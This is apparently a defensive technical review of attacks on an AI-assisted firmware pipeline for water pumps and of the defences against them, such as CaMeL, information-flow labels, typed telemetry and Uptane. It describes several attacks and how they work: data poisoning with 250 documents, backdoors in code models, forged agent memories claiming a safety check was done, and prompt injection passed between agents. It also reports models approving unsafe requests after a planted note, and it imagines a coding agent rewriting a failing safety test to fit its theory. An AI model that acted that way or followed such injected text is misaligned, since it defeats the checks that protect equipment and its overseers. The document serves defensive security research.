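Given false data, the program approved 95 per cent of the unsafe requests in this test, although it ran the usual checks for bad readings; with accurate data, it would have rejected 99 per cent of them. The attacker typically changed no reported voltage by more than about half a per cent. Asking the solar installations for their readings again barely helped, because the attacker sent the same false values.

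Customers' electricity meters report through a separate channel. Xia let the program read four of them near the point where the voltage would rise most. When the program only compared these readings with its estimate, it still approved 58 per cent of the unsafe requests, because ordinary meter error could explain the small differences. When it started from the meter reading and added the predicted rise, it approved about 3 per cent. This check also rejected about a fifth of the safe requests, though Xia had chosen requests close to the limit.

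Attackers who adapted to the check did better, at first getting 87 per cent of the unsafe requests through by falsifying the data used to calculate the predicted rise. After Xia changed the calculation to use the operator's own settings, they still got 20 per cent through. The pump maker would therefore have to protect both the independent reading and the calculation that uses it.

Xia also let three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) make the decisions, with a tool for reading customers' meters. They usually read the meters without being told to, and none of 174 unsafe requests under false data led to an excessive voltage. But when a note from the company that relays the solar data said that verification wasn't required, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none.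 When the data was accurate, the models were cautious, releasing only 68 to 76 per cent of the power they could safely have released.

### Explanations that miss a drift

The models that Raval and colleagues tested had no second measurement for comparison. As well as the hostile labels, the researchers tested false numbers in their simulation of German electricity demand. They added 600 MW, about one and a half times the control program's usual error, to each reading for ten hourly steps. The program's estimate of demand drifted by up to 490 MW, or roughly 0.9 per cent of grid capacity, and recovered within three steps of the last false reading.

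None of the 30 explanations that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini wrote during these steps questioned the readings. GPT-4o described the response to one false reading as routine and attributed it to a "near-term demand uptick".

This is weak evidence that language models can't notice a drift. Each prompt covered a single step, so the model never saw that demand had looked high for hours, and it was told to focus on practical implications rather than the mathematics. Raval and colleagues tried only one size of error and didn't compare the models with a simple statistical detector. If such a detector had also missed the drift, we could learn little about language models from the result. The agents in Xia's test probably did better in large part because they could read other meters, although they also ran on much newer models.

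A language model can also act directly on false numbers. In *RIPA*, an attacker sends the robot made-up laser readings ten times a second in place of the real ones. The model then uses a description of the false readings to decide whether to drive forward, turn or stop.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Poisoned training data changes the model itself, whereas false readings mislead a model only while it receives them or something derived from them. The attacker usually wants to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so they may miss the backdoor.

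Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so they seemed harder to poison. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

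The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random word fragments. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

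The attack worked at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models see more clean text but need fewer examples to learn, and that these two effects roughly cancel out.

Gibberish is easy to measure but not very useful to an attacker, so the team tried two other behaviours in smaller experiments. A model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. This second backdoor came from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and for Llama, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

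None of these models learned to write firmware with a subtly unsafe limit. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a more complex behaviour may need more examples. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The experiments show that an attacker doesn't necessarily need more documents to poison a larger model, but they don't show that 250 web pages can corrupt a current commercial model.

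### Poisoned code and mislabelled alerts

Code models often learn from public repositories, where anyone can publish. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) lists three properties that help a poisoned program get selected as training data. It has to compile, behave like the original program and contain a trigger that is rare in normal code. Such a program would pass the pump maker's tests because it behaves like the original.

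If a model writes insecure code, its developers can try to trace that code to the training files behind it. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) tests a tracing tool, CodeTracer, against eight kinds of backdoor, using about 1.08 million Python files from GitHub. Tracing requires the training files, which the pump maker won't have if it rents another company's model.

*ToxScreen* (2026) looks for backdoors without the training data, though it still needs access to the model's parameters. It tested a list of candidate strings and ranked them by how reliably they caused the bad behaviour. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but ranking can only find a trigger that is on the list. Three methods that tried to construct the trigger mathematically never found it. They produced other strings that made the model misbehave, so a developer could wrongly think he had found the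 backdoor.

The attacks in these studies poison source code, not commit histories. A pump maker that fine-tunes a model on its own commits would also train it on the commit messages, some of which repeat text from the field. Whether an attacker could exploit this remains untested.

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tested poisoning on security alerts, which are closer to device logs. They fine-tuned two small models to label alerts as malicious or benign, but first added 100 malicious alerts from a user named Alice, all labelled benign, to a set of 1,000 artificial alerts. Both poisoned models then labelled every malicious alert from Alice in the test as benign. Their overall accuracy rose from 17 or 18 per cent before fine-tuning to 82.7 per cent, so a company might have taken them for an improvement.

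The poisoned models may have learned to dismiss all alerts, not just Alice's. Before fine-tuning, one model scored 17.3 per cent and never labelled Alice's malicious alerts benign, as would be expected if it called everything malicious and 17.3 per cent of the test alerts were malicious. With that share, a model that called everything benign would score 82.7 per cent, exactly the score of both poisoned models. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how the poisoned models treated other users' malicious alerts, which would settle the question. Even without poisoning, one of the fine-tuned models dismissed 71 per cent of Alice's malicious alerts.

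The attack also requires control over the labels. Someone with access to the pump's maintenance page can enter a username but can't choose the diagnosis an engineer attaches to the record. He could influence the label if the maker trained its next model on the current model's diagnoses, because a false diagnosis in the log could then become a training example.

### Memories of past incidents

An attacker can influence an agent through its memory, without retraining the model. Many agents keep a memory, which is a store of notes and past cases that the harness searches and copies into later prompts. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes an operations agent that turns each solved incident into a reusable repair procedure. Across 11 applications, it resolved recurring faults up to 2.1 times faster than an agent without memory. The survey *Large Language Models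 for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) warns that records of past incidents are both a knowledge base and an attack surface.

The attacker may not need access to the agent's memory to plant content in it. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), the attacker controls only the text that a tool returns in one session. The agent writes its own memory at the end of that session, and the planted content can affect later tasks without further action by the attacker. At the pump maker, this could be the tool that fetches error logs.

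In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) forged an agent's records of its own work. The forged notes stated that an earlier program had already completed a safety check, because a filter can easily block a note that tells the agent to skip the check. Further notes cited the first ones as established practice. The attack worked in up to 100 per cent of trials on agents that handled health records, answered questions or shopped. It also defeated a defence that looks for records that disagree with the majority, because the attacker could forge enough records to form the majority. A filter that examined the structure of the notes reduced the attack's success rate to as low as 0 per cent and blocked none of 326 genuine records, but the team didn't test it against an attacker who knows how it works.

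This attack assumes that the attacker can write to the memory and mark his notes as the agent's own, which takes more access than a failed login. If someone at the pump maker's supplier had that access, he could add a note that the motor had passed its dry-running test, and it would look like any other test result.

An attacker can poison an agent's memory with true information. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents unusual problems with solutions that were correct for those problems but wrong for most others. Each case also described a disaster that might follow from using another method. When the agents reviewed their experience, they turned these special solutions into general rules. The table shows two agents' accuracy on ordinary tasks after they learned from normal or poisoned cases.

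| Task | GPT-4o, normal cases | GPT-4o, poisoned cases | GPT-5.4, normal cases | GPT-5.4, poisoned cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 91% | 40% | 99% | 29% |
| Medicine | 87% | 43% | 93% | 69% |
| Use of tools | 98% | 87% | 100% | 96% |

Wang and colleagues think more capable agents may be more vulnerable. Only the mathematics results support this, and the two agents also used different harnesses.

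At the pump maker, the true case could be a report from a site where a rat had chewed through the pressure sensor's cable. Ignoring the sensor and keeping the pump running was right there, and the operator might add that a hospital would otherwise have lost its water. An agent that stored the rule "keep running if the pressure signal fails" would also apply it to pumps that had run dry. Fact-checking the report wouldn't prevent this, because everything in it is true.

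Security software that learns has a similar weakness. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), the attacker carries out a real attack and lets the defence write a rule in response. The rule keeps blocking the original attack but also causes a lasting loss of service.

One defense is to judge a new memory by its source. *MemSentry* (2026) quarantines everything from an unverified external source, whatever it contains. In its tests, no malicious record from outside got through. Nearly all of the pump maker's useful evidence comes from outside, so an agent with this rule would learn little until a person reviewed the quarantined records. That delay may be acceptable for a product with a few new kinds of fault each month.

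### How long the effects last

| Attack | How long it lasts | How to find it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False readings | Three steps after the last false reading in Raval's test, but longer if someone acted on them | Compare them with a measurement the attacker can't change | Restore the true readings and review decisions based on the false ones |
| Poisoned memory | Until someone removes the record and any rules derived from it | Trace a bad decision to the record and the session that created it | Delete the record and its derivatives, or restore an earlier copy |
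| Poisoned training data | Possibly as long as the model is in use, though clean training can weaken it | Trace bad outputs to training files, or test possible triggers | Retrain without the poisoned files, or return to an earlier model |

Poisoned memory is hard to trace because the attack and the damage happen in separate runs. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) notes that if the attacker changed a stored document from outside the application, investigators may see only the run in which the agent used it. Logs of an agent's tool calls help narrow the search, but investigators still have to read the records themselves. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) found that ordinary use of memory could leave the same pattern in those logs as an attack.

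*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a way to repair a poisoned memory but assumes that only a small fraction of the records are malicious. An attacker who adds many notes that support each other could make that assumption false. Restoring a copy from before the attack avoids this problem, but the maker has to know when the attack began, and the agent loses everything useful it learned after the copy was made.

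A short attack on telemetry can have a lasting effect if the false readings influence firmware releases, the coding agent's memory or training data. Suppose an attacker falsifies pressure readings for two weeks and the agent relaxes a safety limit in response. When correct readings resume, they don't by themselves restore the old limit. The agent may also store the change as a successful repair, and the device's maker may later train a model on it. To undo the attack, the maker would need a record of which readings led to which releases, memories and training examples.

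Nobody seems to have tested that sequence on a fleet of devices. The grid experiments were simulations, the memory experiments used office and reasoning tasks, and Souly and colleagues trained models to produce a few simple behaviours, so the number of pumps an attacker would need can only be calculated. If 20 pumps in a fleet of 10,000 report pressures that are 30 per cent too high, the fleet's average rises by only 0.06 per cent. But an agent that investigates a rare fault looks only at the pumps that report it. If 50 pumps report it and the attacker controls 20 of them, their average rises by 12 per cent. The median would still be a genuine reading, but one of the higher ones. An attacker who extracted a reporting key could imitate more pumps and control the median too, unless the maker gave each pump its own key.

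## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

AIOpsShield protects an operations agent by hiding any text that outsiders have written. This works badly when the best clue is in that text, for example in a technician's remark. In other designs, one model reads the text but has no tools, and a second model decides what to do without seeing the text. These designs limit what an attacker can gain by fooling the first model, on the assumption that this will sometimes happen.

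Willison proposed this division of labour in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built on the idea in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) with CaMeL, which added checks on the data that passes through the system.

### How CaMeL handles a request

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose an engineer at the pump maker asks CaMeL to find out why a pump restarted and send the result to the person responsible for the site.

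1. The planning model reads the engineer's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes the whole job as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It stores the restart records in a variable, and the planning model never sees them.
3. When the plan needs a fact from the records, the interpreter calls the reading model. This model has no tools and returns its answer in a fixed format, such as a fault name or an email address.
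4. The interpreter notes where each value came from and who may read it. It also keeps track of which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or refuses the call after checking the arguments and their origins. One policy allows a password change only if the new password came from the user.

An instruction planted in a username can change the value of a variable, but it can't add a step to the plan. The policies limit what a changed value can do. For example, if the plan took the recipient's address from the restart records, an attacker could try to insert his own address there, and a policy could block sending anything to an address from that source.

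### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, the simulator that GitInject's developers compared with live runs. It has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, chat, banking and travel. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. CaMeL's own developers might have got it to complete more.

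It did better when Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on Claude Haiku 4.5 without any attacks, completing 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 others, the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted. In the remaining 26, a policy blocked a plan.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how CaMeL affects task completion on AssetOpsBench, an industrial benchmark in which one agent delegates maintenance questions to four specialised agents. One task is to list the sensors on a chiller that might help detect an overheating compressor. Across 112 tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points for five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The team had switched the policies off, so the separation and advance planning alone caused this loss. These tasks are the closest to the pump maker's, but the team didn't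 attack the agents in this test.

Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to finish its plan before it saw any data. Sometimes a result showed the need for another step that the plan didn't include. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one, which later steps in the plan then relied on. A pump maker could get a wrong diagnosis this way even without an attacker.

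CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, it needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median AgentDojo task. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters. For a pump maker that investigates a few dozen faults a day, the tasks the agent can no longer complete probably matter more than the extra tokens.

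### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow tracking gives every value two labels, one for secrecy and one for trust. A result takes the secrecy label of its most secret input and the trust label of its least trusted input. A diagnosis based on the maker's specifications and a stranger's username is therefore untrusted.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels in FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Its planner chooses one step at a time, so it doesn't have to write the whole plan in advance. It sees trusted results directly, while untrusted results go into variables. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With GPT-4o it completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent under deterministic policies, and with OpenAI's o1 it completed 16 per cent more. Without the policy checks, attacks got through, so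 hiding text in variables was not enough.

SPA (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) is stricter. For each request, the planner writes one complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. A checker follows the labels through the plan before anything runs. If a tool would receive a value that isn't trusted enough, SPA rejects the plan and doesn't let the planner revise it, so the planner can't arrive at an unsafe plan by trial and error.

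SPA also keeps the labels between requests. Suppose an engineer collects restart records on Monday and asks for a repair on Tuesday. Tuesday's planner receives only a description of the stored records, never their contents. When the plan retrieves the records, they are still labeled untrusted. An instruction in the records therefore can't change the plan.

The next table shows SPA's results with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. "Plan only" means SPA planned in advance but didn't enforce the labels.

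| Test | Attack success, plan only | Attack success, with labels | Tasks completed, plan only | Tasks completed, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 0.4% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Several linked requests | 0.3% | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |

Planning in advance had already stopped nearly every attack in these tests. In the single-request test, enforcing the labels stopped the four attacks out of 949 that still succeeded, but it nearly halved the number of completed tasks. This comparison probably understates the labels' value, because the attacks mostly planted instructions and rarely relied on a false value that took effect only in a later request. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that they tested such delayed attacks only weakly. In the linked test, two of the attacks counted as successes with labels were also harmless, because SPA had rejected the plans.

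SPA loses these tasks mainly because many ordinary jobs pass one tool's untrusted output to another tool that requires trusted input, and SPA rejects such plans. It applies the same restriction to decisions. Suppose a plan contains the step "if the remark mentions a new sensor, recalibrate it". The calibration values come from the maker, but a remark determines whether the step runs, so SPA treats the whole step as untrusted. If recalibration requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan. CaMeL's separation allows branch steering, in which an outsider's text determines which of the steps already in the plan will run.

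A system can relax SPA's rule by letting a program declare an untrusted value acceptable after a check. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) includes such an operation and two restricted versions, but gives no formal account of what the restrictions achieve. Peters-Gill and colleagues also report the paper's finding that CaMeL's interpreter can miss that an untrusted condition affected a value and leave the value marked as trusted.

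Nikolaou and colleagues added a check on the order of steps. Their system, CaMeLoT, can require approval before a computer is isolated, or require that every incident ticket eventually be closed or escalated. It checks every path through a plan before the plan runs and shows the planner any path that breaks a rule. This feedback contains no text from outsiders because no tool has run yet. In a test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The team chose rules that CaMeL wasn't designed to express, so the test shows only that the addition works. At the pump maker, such a rule could require a bench test before every firmware release.

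### When data becomes the next agent's request

The pump maker uses several agents, and protecting each one separately leaves the messages between them unprotected. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that all ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database and coordinating agents both handled an instruction planted in the database as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into the sentence it sent to the messaging agent, which read that sentence as its user's request. The messaging agent's planning model then added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

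The pump maker's diagnosis reaches the coding agent in the same way. Even if both agents used CaMeL, a username included in the diagnosis could reach the coding agent as an instruction.

The team's remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each inter-agent message into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels. The team tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each model in each condition.

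| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two strongest models resisted nearly all these attacks without added defenses. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result does not show it is immune, since attackers in a large competition succeeded against every frontier model they attacked. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than separate CaMeL agents on average, and 0.85 points fewer with the two strongest models. A maker that has already accepted CaMeL's drawbacks therefore has little reason not to close the security gap with multi-CaMeL.

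### Records without sentences

Typed telemetry removes most untrusted text at the source. A device sends values in fixed fields, and a schema defines each field's meaning and unit. *Agent-Native Telemetry* proposes a system in which each record describes a change of state, a measurement, a relation between components or a snapshot of the current state. The pump could report its serial number, the time, a change from "running" to "restarting", a fault code and the motor current. Free text stays in a separate store, and the record contains only a reference to it.

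The researchers introduced 120 faults into two cloud applications and had agents find the causes from different kinds of telemetry. In a separate security test, they planted 50 hostile texts in request headers and error messages, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions and report that everything was healthy. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The F1 score accounts for both missed faults and false alarms, with 1 being perfect.

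| Telemetry | Hijacked (of 50) | Tokens per incident | F1 score | Average time to find the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text logs | 39 | 48,250 | 0.777 | 218 s |
| OpenTelemetry, a common structured format | 31 | 34,180 | 0.867 | 184 s |
| Typed records | 0 | 11,460 | 0.902 | 98 s |
| Typed records with a map of the system | 0 | 3,820 | 0.953 | 46 s |

The map shows the agent which components depend on each other and which checks have failed, so the last row doesn't measure the effect of typed records alone. The OpenTelemetry results show that structure alone gives little protection if the fields can still hold untrusted text.

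In 48 of the 50 attacks on each typed system, the agent diagnosed the fault without opening any free text. In the other two, it opened the text, which was marked as untrusted, but did not follow the attacker's instruction. With no successes in 50 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the attack success rate still extends to about 7 per cent. GPT-4o was also never hijacked when using typed records, but both models date from 2024.

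These faults, such as crashing services and slow connections, were visible in the structured data. At the pump maker, where a technician's remark may be the best clue, the agent would probably have to open the free text more often.

Typed records suit physical devices because most of a controller's data is already numeric. But every firmware version would have to support the schema, and any text field in it, such as the site name, would again give an attacker a way to get text to the model. Devices in this system also sign their records, which reveals later changes and gaps, but the design depends on the device recording accurate data.

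### What an attacker can do with three bits

A remark can still contribute to a diagnosis if the reading model passes on very little of it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a design in which the reading model can send the acting model only values of certain types, not free text. For example, the pump maker's reading model could be limited to eight codes: dry running, overheated motor, blocked rotor, slow pressure sensor, dead pressure sensor, low voltage, controller fault or unknown. An ordinary program would reject any other answer.

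The information that a noiseless channel can carry in one use is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, as *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains. For the fault codes, this is

log₂(8) = 3 bits per call.

A username of 100 characters, chosen from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, can carry 100 × log₂(95), or about 657 bits, which is enough for a false diagnosis with a remedy. A three-bit fault code can't hold a command or the address of a malicious package. Twenty calls could carry 60 bits, about as much as nine characters, but the acting model would receive 20 fault codes with nothing to indicate that they encode text.

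Costa and colleagues build this idea into FIDES's labels, which rank a yes-or-no answer below a choice from a list and a choice from a list below free text. A policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source because such an answer limits the source's influence to one bit.

Even one bit of the reader's output can decide whether a motor burns out. Suppose a pump has run dry, and an attacker's text makes the reader choose "slow pressure sensor". The planned response to that code is to wait longer for the sensor before stopping the motor. The attacker can therefore do harm without sending a command, by selecting one that the maker wrote.

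The maker should therefore ask what happens if the reader picks the worst of the eight codes. The maker could let a code start only responses that are safe for every fault, such as stopping the pump and sending a technician. It could also require a second piece of evidence, such as a timing test of the sensor, before extending the waiting time. If the controller already records a numeric fault code, ordinary software can read it, so no model has to choose one.

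The reader model needs an "unknown" code because it would otherwise have to label an unfamiliar fault as a familiar one. An attacker could make the model choose "unknown" every time, which would waste engineers' time but not change the firmware.

### Can anyone plan a diagnosis in advance?

Designs that plan ahead seem poorly suited to diagnosis, because an engineer reads one log, forms a theory and uses it to decide where to look next. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of actions solves it for all possible data, and give the example of completing whatever is due today on a to-do list. Most incidents are also data-dependent. The failures on AssetOpsBench suggest that the difficulty is real, although stronger models lost less performance.

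One response is to write the possibilities into the plan as branches, but this can make plans very long. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applied CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop computer, the planner wrote about three times as much output as all the reading calls combined. A pump has far fewer possible states than a desktop, and GE Vernova's power-plant assistant already works with fixed search plans. Branches should therefore work for a pump's recurring faults, but they can't cover a fault that nobody anticipated.

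Another approach is to let the acting model keep adapting but show it only short, checked values. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the main agent starts a separate worker for each tool call. The worker reads the raw result and returns only values in a declared format, which the main agent uses to decide what to do next. Attacks succeeded in 2.19 per cent of AgentDojo trials with this isolation alone, and in 0.78 per cent with additional checks. The full system completed 64.36 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.54 per cent for an unprotected agent.

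This is the most encouraging result for diagnosis, since the system completes no fewer tasks. But it gives up the guarantee that an outsider's text can't change the sequence of steps. The protection also depends on the formats, because a free-text field could let a false diagnosis through.

Some systems check the agent's actions instead of protecting its plan. *Agent libOS* (2026) checks an agent's authority each time it acts, but doesn't claim to prevent untrusted data from redirecting the agent. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, which monitors what the agent does to the operating system and stops actions that don't fit the user's request. Argus works with existing agents, whereas CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the program that runs the tools. It stopped between 61.1 and 100 per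 cent of attacks, depending on the model. It would be less useful against a bad firmware change, because a coding agent is supposed to edit source files.

The pump maker could let one agent investigate freely with read-only tools and have another change the code. An attacker might fool the first agent completely, but it would pass only a fault code and the numbers of the affected pumps to the coding agent, which would work from the source code and the maker's specifications. If the fault code was "unknown", an engineer would read the full report. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement on equipment, and the coding agent might often need more detail than a fault code provides.

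### Attacks that survive perfect separation

Even if no outsider's text reached the planning model, attacks using false readings would still work, because a typed field accepts a wrong pressure as readily as a correct one. False statements in documents could also get through. FIDES can allow a message to contain untrusted text as long as the recipient comes from a trusted source, so a trusted plan could put a false bearing temperature into a work order and send it to the right technician. SPA can replace untrusted values with a mark before it displays a result, but a work order without the temperature would also be of little use.

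All these designs trust the user's request, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this as a gap in CaMeL. An engineer who pastes a customer's ticket into the request gives the customer's words the same authority as his own. Instruction files gained their authority in a similar way in the tests of code reviewers, and a pipeline can prevent this by loading only the owner's version of those files.

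Tool descriptions can also carry hostile text to the planner, which normally reads them. SPA has a mode in which the planner first describes the tools it needs and the system then looks for real ones that match. About three quarters of the runs in this mode failed because the system couldn't find a match, so for now the pump maker would do better to install few tools and check their descriptions.

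Separation does not protect against an attacker who has stolen a publishing credential or poisoned a build cache, because the attacker can then change the release without influencing a model. It may offer some protection against a backdoor in the planning model, because a trigger hidden in an error log would never reach that model, but a trigger that engineers type themselves, such as the name of a pump, still would.

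## Checks between the model's output and the device

If a harmful change gets past the defences around the models, it still has to pass several checks before it affects a motor.

The pump maker's firmware stops the motor if the inlet pressure stays too low for 2 seconds. In one possible bad update, the coding agent raises this limit to 60 seconds because an attacker has used the username field to blame some restarts on a sensor that briefly reads too low. Users at most sites will notice nothing, but where a well runs dry, the motor will run without water for a minute, long enough in this example to ruin its seals.

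### Signatures and build records

The firmware's signature covers only the finished file. Provenance is a record of the source, steps and machine that produced it. SLSA, the standard for secure builds, grades these records. At level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and prevents them from accessing its signing key. This isolation must stop one build from putting false entries into a cache that another uses. The TanStack attackers exploited the lack of this protection.

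A related system, in-toto, can cover steps before and after the build. The maker signs a layout that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which files may go in and come out. Whoever carries out a step signs a list of hashes, or short fingerprints, of the files. A program then checks that the files leaving one step match those entering the next. If someone swaps a library between review and compilation, the hashes won't match, provided the build recorded that library.

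The bad update passes all these checks because every step happened as recorded. Such records usually begin with the source code and leave out the reason for a change. But in-toto lets users define their own statement types, so the maker could add one that lists the log records, prompt and model version behind each commit. This wouldn't stop the update, but an investigator could later find the tainted username and every other release that relied on it.

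### Dividing the authority to update

Uptane is an update framework for vehicles, which contain many small computers that need different firmware. It divides signing authority between two repositories. The image repository holds signed descriptions of the firmware files the vehicle maker has released, and the maker keeps its most important keys offline. The director repository looks up what a vehicle has installed and signs a list of what that vehicle should install next. The director has to answer vehicles at any hour, so its key is on an online server, where an attacker can steal it more easily.

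A computer that runs the full check installs a file only if the director and image repositories describe it identically. Someone who steals the director's key can therefore choose only among files that the image repository already lists. The computer also refuses any version older than the one it has installed. Some small computers check only the director's signature and rely on the vehicle's main computer to run the full check first.

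| Attack on the pump maker | Signature alone | Signed build record | Uptane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the file on its way to the pump | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| A thief publishes a file with a stolen online key | Misses it | Stops it if recipients require the record | Stops it unless the thief also has the image repository's keys |
| An altered library enters through the build cache | Misses it | Level 3 isolation should prevent it | Misses it |
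| A misled agent changes a limit and a colleague approves | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

If pumps used Uptane, a stolen token like the one used to publish an unauthorized release of the real Cline package would not be enough to attack them. Uptane would not by itself stop the bad pump update, because the maker's own staff would sign it offline as an ordinary release. Using the offline key requires a person to act, but that helps only if the person has examined more than the file's name.

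### Release notes, component lists and the code

The model that drafts the release notes reads the agent's commit message and writes "Improved tolerance of slow pressure sensors". This note describes the agent's intention accurately but leaves out the dry well.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components that customers can use to look up known flaws. The list would not reveal the bad update, which changes one number and no components, so only the firmware's own version differs between the old and new lists. A list of names and versions would also miss an altered library that kept its name and version number.

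The maker should have ordinary code compare the new source with the last released source, because a false comment in the code could mislead a model doing the comparison. The result should appear next to the notes and the component list. In this case, it would show that one line changes the low-pressure limit from 2,000 to 60,000 milliseconds. The program can also hold a list of the values that protect the motor and require an engineer's signature whenever one of them changes, since it can't judge whether a change is wise.

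The finished file can also contain malicious code that isn't in the source. Comparing two compiled files is often hard, because a small change in the source can shift much of the machine code. A reproducible build avoids this problem by having two machines compile the same source independently. The maker checks that the two files are identical before signing. If they differ, one machine may have added something. The machines need separate caches, because a shared cache could put the same altered library in both files.

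### Tests on a simulated pump

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting with simple tests that are quick to repeat, then moving to more realistic ones outside production, including hardware-in-the-loop tests. In these, a real controller runs the new firmware while a program simulates the rest of the pump. The program calculates the pressure and motor current, sends them to the controller as electrical signals, and reads the controller's commands. Testers can repeatedly simulate a well running dry without damaging a motor.

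One such test would catch the bad update. Testers lower the pressure and find that the controller now takes 60 seconds to stop the motor instead of 2. But the coding agent also writes tests, and an agent with a false theory will write tests that fit it, such as one that requires the pump to keep running through 50 seconds of low readings. It might also rewrite the old test that now fails and describe it as outdated. The maker should keep the motor protection tests where the agent can't edit them and let the motor's designers set the limits.

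A simulation includes only what its developers put into it. If they assumed that the pump's seals survive a minute without water, the update would pass even if real seals fail sooner. Testing that assumption means running a real pump dry, which may destroy it, so the maker can do this for a change to motor protection but not for every commit.

### The first 200 pumps

In a staged rollout, the maker updates a small share of the fleet first and watches it before continuing. With 20,000 pumps, a first stage of 1 per cent exposes 200. If the update makes a share q of pumps fail during the observation period, and the failures are independent, the chance of seeing at least one is

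1 − (1 − q)^200.

If a release goes first to 200 of 20,000 pumps, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 87 per cent if the release makes one pump in a hundred fail, but only 18 per cent if it makes one in a thousand fail. Even when none of the 200 fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which would mean nearly 300 failures among the remaining 19,800 pumps.

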